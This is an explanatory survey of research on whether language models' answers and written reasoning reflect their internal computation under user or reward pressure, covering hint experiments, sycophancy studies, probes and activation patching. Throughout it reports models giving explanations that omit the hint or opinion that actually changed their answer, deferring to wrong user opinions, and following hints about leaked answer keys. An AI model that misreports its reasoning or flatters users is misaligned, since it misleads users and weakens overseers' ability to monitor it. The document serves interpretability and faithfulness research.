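# Whether a language model's stated judgments match its internal computation under reward or user pressure

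## What it means for a statement to match a model's computation

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. When asked a question, it can give an answer and an explanation of that answer, which together make up its stated judgment. Researchers in AI safety and interpretability study whether a stated judgment matches the computation that produced it, mostly when the model is under user pressure or reward pressure. User pressure is anything in a conversation that favours a conclusion without giving evidence for it in the content of the question. Reward pressure is training that rewards a model for reaching or asserting a conclusion whether or not its internal state supports that conclusion.

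Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks the same question in a fresh conversation and adds that an expert chose B. The model now answers B and argues for it from the subject matter alone, without mentioning the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, built thousands of test prompts on this pattern, some with an expert's opinion and some with other cues. In one example they print in full, Qwen-3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered A to a school science question but switched to B when a metadata tag in the prompt marked B as correct. Its justification for B did not mention the tag.

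### Two kinds of mismatch

In the case of the expert, the model's answer may differ from its own estimate of the truth, if part of the network still represents A as more likely when the model answers B. The explanation may also differ from the cause of the answer, since the expert's opinion changed the answer but the explanation gives only reasons from the subject matter.

The model's switch from A to B is good evidence that its explanation left out the cause, but much weaker evidence that its answer differs from its estimate. An expert's opinion is some reason to change one's mind, so the model's estimate may also have moved to B. If it did, the model gave the answer it rated most likely, and only its explanation fails to match its computation.

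Suppose instead the model writes that A looks right on the merits, but that an expert chose B and it will defer to the expert. This explanation names the cause of the answer, even though the answer differs from the one the model's own assessment favours. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer, mention cues like this significantly more reliably than other models.

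Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated judgment reflects the computation that produced it. A faithful statement can therefore be false. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" and explain that it recalls Sydney as the capital. The answer matches the model's estimate and the explanation gives the real cause, but the answer is wrong. In the opening case, if the expert was right, switching to B made the model more accurate, but its explanation was still unfaithful.

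In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against scoring faithfulness with an answer key, because a method should explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. They also advise against asking people to rate explanations, because people can only rate plausibility, or how convincing an explanation sounds. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since it loses information by approximating a process, and they argue for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

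An honest person says what they believe, and the closest equivalent in a model is an answer that matches its estimate of the truth. But calling an answer dishonest also suggests an intention to deceive, which a gap between the answer and the estimate does not establish by itself.

### How a model computes and learns

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model computes a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes it through a stack of layers. These vectors are the model's activations. Each layer adds its own contribution to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, give the sum in a form that simplifies to

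hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the input token and hₙ is the residual stream after layer n. The a terms are what each layer's attention module adds, mostly information from other tokens. The m terms are what a second module adds by transforming the vector without drawing on other tokens. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

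Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a model produces in this way before its final answer. The model uses the earlier tokens to compute each later one, so the reasoning can help determine the answer. But the answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning, since the model has already processed the question and the expert's opinion when the reasoning begins.

Many current models write their reasoning in a separate block and then give a shorter reply, and the two texts can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, only the reply did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. These figures come from keyword matching, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that the hint determined its answer.

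A model first learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on material chosen for the behaviour they want, such as examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes replies that are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which reply they would choose and so provides the score. With an automatic checker, a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on the model's code.

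A checker that scores only the final answer gives the same reward whether the reasoning led to the answer or merely accompanied it. Researchers disagree about whether this harms faithfulness. Chua and Evans suggested that rule-based rewards make reasoning more faithful, though they lacked technical documentation for some of the models they tested. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later result in which training with a checker lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. The later result should count for more because it measured a change under training, while Chua and Evans offered a conjecture about finished models.

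### Origins of the question

The worry first arose about models trained on human preferences. People may like to hear that they are right, so a model that learns from their choices may become sycophantic, agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user added that they were "really not sure". When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The team also analysed 15,000 comparisons from a preference dataset and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although no single feature of a reply changed its probability of being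 preferred by more than about 6%.

More recent work suggests that preference data is an even weaker cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They graded replies in three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. In that dataset, the preferred reply was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two datasets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

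Studies of sycophancy mainly compare answers, but Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) examined explanations. They gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer, and found cases in which the final answer followed the bias while the written reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without using biased examples. They cut an assistant's reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and recorded whether the answer changed. The results of cutting it short varied widely between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

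An answer that stays the same when the written reasoning is removed suggests that the model settled on it beforehand. The reasoning may still be faithful, because it may correctly describe how the model reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had no separate way to learn what the model's real internal process was. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

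### Encoded and used information

Activations offer a more direct view of the process, and researchers often use three tools to study them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations, such as whether a statement is true or which option a hint named. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. The logit lens applies the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows the answer that would score highest if computation stopped there. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another, for example from the run without the expert into the run with the expert, and test whether the answer changes accordingly.

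Only patching intervenes in the computation. Probes and the logit lens show what an observer can decode from the activations, but the model may not use all of that information. In an example close to the opening case, Mirtaheri and Belkin fitted probes to activations from the end of the written reasoning, using responses that did not openly mention the hint. For Qwen-3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B, the probes identified the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy, compared with 20 to 25% by chance. Accuracy stayed high even when the model's final answer did not follow the hint, so the hint's presence in the activations cannot by itself explain why a model follows it.

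Barez and colleagues list several ways a successful probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A flexible enough classifier can also find patterns in noise, so careful studies fit the probe to random labels as well and compare the two scores. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the view that a simple linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe may pick up features the network doesn't use.

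Using a linear probe gives only limited assurance that the model uses what the probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of recurring components, or features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

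In the one model and one task tested, a feature's weight in the probe was not a reliable guide to its role in the answer. This does not mean the probe was useless. Its direction as a whole influences the model's behaviour, and when Tiwari and colleagues selected features by how active they were as well as by weight, those features flipped 17.6% of answers.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects changed the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the number from those activations. In the final layer, the probes did well but patching had no effect. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may use information even if removing it changes nothing, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

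*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts "believes" in quotation marks when describing what the logit lens shows after each layer. The caution is sound, because "the model believes A" is shorthand for a measurement. It may mean that the logit lens ranks A first at a certain layer, that the model gives A the highest probability among the options, or that a truth probe scores A above B. These measurements can disagree, and each has weaknesses. Using the logit lens, for instance, assumes that an intermediate layer already stores information in the format that the final matrix takes, which may not hold. The same measurement can also give different results when the prompt changes. In the opening case, the option probabilities would probably favour A without the sentence about the expert and might favour B with it. Whether the model said B while "believing" A then depends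 on which of these two results a researcher treats as the model's estimate of the truth.

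## Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure

Researchers can test whether pressure changed a model's answer by asking the same question with and without the pressure and comparing the two answers. They don't have to settle which measurement counts as the model's estimate of the truth. The test also needs no access to activations, so it works on commercial models whose developers keep the network private.

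### The paired-prompt test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question in a fresh conversation, with a hint that points to one of the options.
3. Compare the two answers and keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Read the model's explanation in those cases, usually with a second language model as the judge, and record whether it acknowledges the hint.

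In the notation of Mirtaheri and Belkin, h is the hinted option, ans⊥ is the model's answer to the plain prompt, and ansₕ is its answer to the prompt with the hint. They sort the responses to hinted prompts into three categories:

- Motivated (ans⊥ ≠ h, ansₕ = h): the model switches to the hinted option.
- Aligned (ans⊥ = h, ansₕ = h): the model gives the hinted option, but it gave the same answer without the hint.
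- Resistant (ans⊥ ≠ h, ansₕ = ans⊥): the model keeps its original answer against the hint.

Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the options are Jupiter (A), Saturn (B), Earth (C) and Mercury (D). The model answers A, which is correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin write a hinted prompt for every option, so the model then answers the question four more times. The results might look like this:

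| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A (Jupiter) | A | Aligned |
| B (Saturn) | B | Motivated |
| C (Earth) | A | Resistant |
| D (Mercury) | A | Resistant |

Only the hint towards Saturn changed the answer. Each question can have at most one aligned response, because only one hint matches the plain answer, but a four-option question can have up to three motivated ones. A model might also answer Earth when given the hint towards Mercury, which fits none of the categories. Mirtaheri and Belkin found few such cases.

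The categories depend only on the answers, so they miss any influence that leaves the answer unchanged. In the aligned case, the model may have copied the hint instead of working out the answer, even though it would have answered Jupiter without the hint. In the resistant cases, it may have considered the hint at length and rejected it.

### Which hints change answers

Mirtaheri and Belkin tried three hints on Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The expert hint is a sentence attributing a certain answer to an expert. The prior-answer hint is a reply inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it, and the user then asks for the model's reasoning and a final answer. The metadata hint is the option's letter inside a tag labelled as the correct choice.

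The prior-answer hint produced the largest share of motivated responses, followed by the expert hint and then the metadata hint. Models resisted the hints most often on algebra problems, where they can check an option by calculation, and switched answers much more readily on commonsense questions.

This ranking of hints does not hold everywhere. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose developers publish the trained network. The questions came from MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and each type of hint went into 5,976 prompts. The numbers of switches were:

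| Hint | Switches to the hinted option |
|---|---|
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 |
| Answer that the automated grading system expects | 2,829 |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 |
| Answer key in a metadata tag | 1,531 |
| Model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 650 |
| Options reordered so that the hinted one comes first | 186 |

Here the prior-answer hint was among the weakest. Young only told the models that they had chosen the option in a previous conversation, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin placed the answer in the model's own turn. The wording may explain much of the difference, although the models differed too. Chua and Evans also placed an answer in the model's turn, and the switch rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because a hint's strength depends on its wording and on the model,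 a result for one "prior-answer hint" may not apply to another.

### How often models acknowledge a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two reasoning models with six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity is unlikely to explain the omissions.

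Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven models that lack reasoning training. Their judge counted a response as acknowledging the cue only if it made clear that the cue had led the model to pick this option instead of another. Repeating the cue was not enough. The table gives the percentage of switches that each model acknowledged, for six of their cues.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best of the seven other models |
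|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59 | 68 | 47 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | 34 | 47 | 16 | 2 |
| A black square marking the answer in worked examples | 25 | 35 | 17 | 4 |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 25 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| A prior answer in the model's own turn | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The reasoning models did better on almost every cue but were far from reliable. They acknowledged the professor most often and almost never admitted giving in when a user questioned their answer. Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others, and that citing a professor is more respectable than giving in to "Are you sure?".

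A model can also cite a cue that made no difference to its answer. When Gemini named the professor's opinion as the reason for its answer, it had switched answers in only 24% of cases, compared with 63% for DeepSeek-R1 and 68% for QwQ-32B-Preview. So an acknowledgement doesn't prove influence either, and Gemini's 68% rate in the table is partly due to it citing the professor even when it hadn't switched.

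Newer models acknowledge hints more often, at least in Young's measurements from early 2026. Across the 12 models and the five hints that added text to the prompt, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, at 89.9%. Model size had little to do with the rate. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the switches after the unauthorised-access hint, 53.9% after the professor's opinion and 35.5% after the prior-answer hint. This fits Chua and Evans's table, where models also least often acknowledged the influence of their own earlier answers and of pressure from the user.

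Part of the apparent improvement comes from differences in measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judges applied different criteria. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young isolated the effect of the judge by scoring the same 10,276 switches in three ways. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Using a panel of three language models to classify the cases without a keyword raised the figure to 82.6%. The 69.7% above came from using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

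The methods disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the panel method found acknowledgements in 97.3% of switches and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method counted an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. The ranking of models also changed with the method, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first by the panel method and seventh by Claude's verdicts. Young therefore advises against comparing rates between studies that use different judges. By both methods, however, 11 of the 12 models acknowledged more than half of their switches, and none acknowledged all of them.

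The best commercial models are not necessarily better at disclosing their use of hints. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models on 60 questions each. Dhoot measured how often each model followed a simple hint without disclosing it, then subtracted how often the model chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 38 points for GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from the same company. OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and these may omit some acknowledgements of the hint.

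Dhoot also found that following hints and hiding them are separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was average at disclosing them, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and disclosed them least. A low switching rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be open about the switches it does make.

### When deferring is reasonable

One might object that a model does nothing wrong by changing its answer when an expert disagrees. People rely on testimony all the time, and a Stanford professor is probably right more often than a small language model. Suppose a model gives Jupiter a 60% chance of being correct, Saturn 20%, and Earth and Mercury 10% each. It then learns that an expert chose Saturn. If the expert is right 90% of the time and errs equally often towards each wrong option, the chance that Saturn is correct becomes, by Bayes' rule,

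(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.033 + 0.20 × 0.033) ≈ 0.87

where the last term in the denominator covers Earth and Mercury together. A model that trusted the expert this much ought to switch, even though the expert is mistaken in this case.

Some models appear to reason this way. In one example from Chua and Evans, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered a question about the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. Its initial analysis favoured A, but a professor had chosen B. The model called this "a crucial piece of information", looked for readings of Ross that would support B, and settled on B. Chua and Evans expect rewards for correct answers to make reasoning more faithful, partly because a model that discusses the professor in writing can weigh the professor's expertise against the weakness of the arguments for that answer.

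The objection is right that a switch shows the hint influenced the answer but not whether that influence was reasonable. The evidence of an unfaithful explanation comes from the fourth step of the test. A model that argues for Saturn from the planets' rotation alone leaves out the hint that caused its answer, even if deferring to the hint was sensible.

The objection is also weaker for some hints than for others. An answer key in a metadata tag is arguably better evidence than a professor's opinion, but a model's own earlier answer adds little to what the model can already work out. Yet the prior-answer hint had the largest effect on Mirtaheri and Belkin's models, so the quality of the evidence cannot fully explain why models switch answers.

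Some researchers question the fourth step as well. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the hint may be left out because statements in written reasoning usually serve a purpose, and mentioning the hint may not help the model reach an answer. On this account, the reasoning is often more than a justification written after the fact. The hint may bias the steps towards Saturn, but those steps may still produce the answer.

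This is a good argument against treating every omission as a cover story. But a reader who saw only the argument from rotation would wrongly expect the model to choose Saturn without the expert too. The explanation is unfaithful because it omits what decided between the options, even if each of its steps contributed to the answer. The paired-prompt test cannot show how much those steps contributed, because it does not intervene on the reasoning.

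### Switches the hint did not cause

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Mirtaheri and Belkin, Chua and Evans, and Young reduced this noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Even then, a trivial change in the prompt can change the answer. When Chua and Evans added only the words "Please answer this question:", models changed their answers on 1 to 4% of questions.

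The professor's opinion changed the three reasoning models' answers on 8 to 19% of questions, too often for noise to explain. Weaker cues are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking switched answers on 2.2% of questions after the prior-answer cue and on 1.4% after the neutral phrase. The prior-answer cue may have caused few of the switches that followed it, so the model's 0% rate of acknowledging it is poor evidence of concealment. Noise could also affect Young's results, because Young asked each model each plain question only once and compared that answer with the answers under all six hints. One atypical plain answer could therefore create several false switches.

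Repeating the runs gives better estimates of how often a hint changes the answer, but does not identify the individual answers that it changed. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out what repeated runs can establish. Let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint in which the model gives the hinted answer, and p₀ the share without the hint. If p₁ is larger than p₀, the hint caused at least a fraction

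R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers. Let T be the share of all hinted answers in which a judge finds the hint's influence in the reasoning. The share the judge finds among the answers that the hint really caused, r, then lies between two bounds:

max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, T / R)

For example, a model might choose Saturn in 50 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint then caused at least 30 of the 50 Saturn answers, and R is 0.6. Suppose the judge finds the hint's influence in 30 of the 50, so T is also 0.6. Those 30 could be exactly the answers that the hint caused, in which case the judge caught them all. They could also include 20 answers that the model would have given anyway, in which case the judge caught only 10 of the 30 that the hint caused. The true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, and more runs would not narrow the range. If the model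 never gives the hinted answer without the hint, the two bounds are equal and give the exact rate.

The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to describe the role of hints in its reasoning, and scored it on how well a judge could detect the hints' influence without raising false alarms. On one set of logic problems, the score rose by 12.45 points under the upper bound and fell by 6.22 points under the lower bound. Earlier work used only the upper bound, which would have shown an improvement here.

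### What a single response leaves open

The paired-prompt test requires two runs, one with pressure and one without. Outside an experiment, a person usually has one response to one prompt, which may already contain their opinion. If the model disagrees with them, it has not followed their opinion. If it agrees, the response may be motivated, meaning that the opinion changed the answer, or aligned, meaning that the model would have given the same answer anyway. The answer alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

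A match between a model's answer and a hint is stronger evidence that the model used the hint when the hint is wrong. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, count a model as relying on a hint under the same condition as a motivated response. On school maths problems, two of their models' answers matched randomly chosen wrong hints less than 1% of the time, so a model that gives such an answer after a hint has almost certainly followed it. As a harder case, they used correct answers as hints. One small model, trained to exploit hints, solved 98.6% of the problems with a correct hint and 59.5% without one. In roughly six out of ten cases where its answer matched the hint, it would therefore probably have given the same answer anyway.

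Users are often right, so the harder version is closer to ordinary use. A user could check a response by removing their opinion from the prompt and asking again, but this doubles the computation and requires them to know what to remove. A long conversation may reveal the user's view in many places. This is why Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to distinguish motivated from aligned responses using only the activations from the hinted run.

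## Where in the network a user's opinion changes the answer

The paired-prompt test can show that a user's opinion changed an answer, but not how. With open-weight models, researchers can compare the activations from the two runs layer by layer to look for where they diverge. Wang and colleagues did this for wrong opinions on exam questions, and several teams have since extended the work, often using the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One aim is to learn whether a model that agrees with the user first reached a different answer.

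### How often models follow a wrong opinion

Wang and colleagues tested seven models of similar size from different families on MMLU questions. In the opinion condition, a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" came before the question and named one of the three wrong options at random. The prompt asked for a single letter, so the models wrote no reasoning. On average, they gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

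These figures include answers that would have matched the user's anyway. A model guessing at random would pick the user's wrong option a quarter of the time. Even the lowest rate is well above that, so the opinions had an effect.

The team also varied the user's claimed expertise, from a novice who had "just started exploring this topic" to a recognised expert. They report that this changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. They also report that agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the user spoke in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else ("they believe"). Their detailed results complicate the finding about expertise. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the wrong opinion.

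| Model | First person, beginner | First person, advanced | Third person, beginner | Third person, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

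With first-person prompts, Pythia's agreement rate rose by 7.2 points with expertise, more than the stated maximum, but most of the other models agreed slightly less with experts. With third-person prompts, four models agreed with experts 6 to 11 points more often than with beginners. Wang and colleagues concluded that models do not represent expertise internally, because the activations for the three expertise levels largely overlapped, but the third-person results make that hard to accept as a general claim.

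Later work contradicts it more directly. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical licensing questions followed by a hint that someone thought a wrong option was correct. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

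The two teams worded and placed their hints differently. Joswin and colleagues wrote theirs in the third person, and expertise also mattered for several of Wang and colleagues' models with third-person hints. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question, while Wang and colleagues put it before. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised agreement in all five models tested, by 2.6 to 9.9 points. Claimed expertise can therefore matter, but how much depends on the prompt.

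### Following the answer through the layers

To find where the preference changes, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the scores, or logits, of the four answer letters. They then rescaled each letter's logit to a Decision Score between 0 and 1:

DS(x) = (lₓ − min) / (max − min + ε)

Here lₓ is the logit of option x, and min and max are the lowest and highest of the four logits. The constant ε is 10⁻⁹ and only prevents division by zero.

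Take the question about the planet with the shortest day, where Jupiter (A) is correct and the user believes it is Saturn (B). Suppose that at some layer the logits are 12 for A, 14 for B, 10 for C and 11 for D. The lowest is 10 and the highest is 14, so the scores are:

- A: (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5
- B: (14 − 10) / 4 = 1
- C: (10 − 10) / 4 = 0
- D: (11 − 10) / 4 = 0.25

Saturn is the most likely of the four options at this layer, with a probability of 83%. But the Decision Score doesn't measure the absolute size of the gaps between logits. Logits of 12.00, 12.02, 11.98 and 11.99 would give the same four scores, but each option would have a probability of about 25%. The score shows only the order of the options and their relative spacing, so a score of 1 can reflect a negligible preference.

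In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer and the user's answer had similar average scores through the first ten layers, whether or not the user stated an opinion. The two conditions separated at around layers 16 to 19. The model developed a preference for the correct answer when the user stated no opinion, but a stated opinion moved the preference towards the user's answer, which was dominant by about layer 19. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar shift at layer 22.

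The team also measured how much the opinion changed the model's predictions as a whole. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence between the logit lens's predictions with and without the user's opinion was negligible through the early and middle layers and, in Llama, peaked at around layer 23. Wang and colleagues infer that sycophancy develops in two stages, first a change in the preferred answer and then a deeper change in the model's representations.

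The delay is weak evidence for a second stage, because KL divergence also depends on how concentrated the predictions are. Suppose the opinion makes two letters swap probabilities. If the probabilities were 2% and 1%, the divergence is 0.007 (using natural logarithms), but if they were 80% and 5%, it is 2.08. The logit lens tends to give more concentrated predictions in later layers, so the divergence could keep growing after the preference has changed, even if nothing else happens.

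### Patching the opinion in and out

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to test which activations cause the answer, because the Decision Score only describes how the preference develops. When they copied Llama's activations at one layer from the plain run into the opinion run, agreement with the user fell by 36%. When they copied activations from the opinion run into the plain run, agreement on the plain prompts rose to 47%.

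These effects are large, but they do not show where in the network the opinion acts. The team patched the layer where they judged the KL divergence to be greatest. They give this as layer 32, though they earlier placed the peak near layer 23. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and little follows the last one except the matrix that converts activations into token scores, so patching there is nearly the same as replacing one run's output with the other's. The 47% is close to the 46 to 49% of answers in which Llama agreed with users who described their expertise. An opinion that took effect at any earlier layer would produce the same result.

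Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched each layer in turn. They used MMLU questions from science, medicine and engineering, and kept only those that the model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user gave an opinion. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options and stated no opinion. If the correct answer, Jupiter, moves from A to B, the model should change its answer from A to B to follow the new labels. Comparing this change with the sycophantic one separates how the model processes an opinion from how it ordinarily selects an answer.

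They measured how far each patch restored the original answer. Let Δ be the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. The restored fraction is

(Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed)

where "changed" is the run with the opinion or the swapped letters. If Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run, and a patch brings it up to 1, the patch has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the original preference.

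For the swapped letters in Llama, patching the final token had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from then on. The logit lens showed the same boundary, with all four options near 25% up to layer 16. But for the user's opinion, patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the final token and begun to affect the answer several layers before the logit lens showed any preference.

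Chen and colleagues traced this information to particular attention heads, the components of an attention module that each draw information from earlier tokens independently. One group of early heads carried the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's option from these heads' output in the opinion run, but read the correct answer poorly in both runs. A later group selected the answer in all conditions, and its output encoded whichever answer the model was about to give. Disabling a small set of the early heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

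The early heads did more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most influential were the same when the user described an option without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten were also the same for questions without answer letters.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied the later stage in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, using short passages that argued for a wrong answer. In Llama 3, a single attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect. It copied whichever option it attended to, and a successful passage redirected its attention from the correct option to the wrong one. The head's output formed four separate clusters, one for each option, and persuasion moved it from one cluster to another in a single jump, with no gradual loss of confidence in the correct answer. The team found the same mechanism in Qwen 3, OLMo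 2 and Gemma 3.

### Whether the model overrides a correct judgment

Wang and colleagues report from their Decision Scores that when the user states an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Their title says that truth is "overridden", but the scores don't show the model settling on Jupiter and then switching to Saturn, as that word suggests. The plain run shows that the model can produce the correct answer, but not that it did so in the run with the opinion. Taken alone, the result is weak evidence that the model held one judgment and stated another. It fits at least as well with the opinion changing the model's judgment while it was forming.

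The head-level findings mostly support this second account. In Llama, the opinion reaches the final token before the answer does and then influences which option the later heads retrieve. Sun and colleagues also found little sign of a chosen option in the activations just before the layer-17 head acted.

But the early layers could also have held a correct judgment that the logit lens cannot detect, because they may not store information in the format the lens assumes. Wang and colleagues note in their appendix that early readings tend to be generic and less concentrated. An early reading with no clear preference may therefore mean that the model has none, or that the lens can't decode it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the lens did not detect the user's opinion until layer 17, even though the opinion affected the answer from about layer 12.

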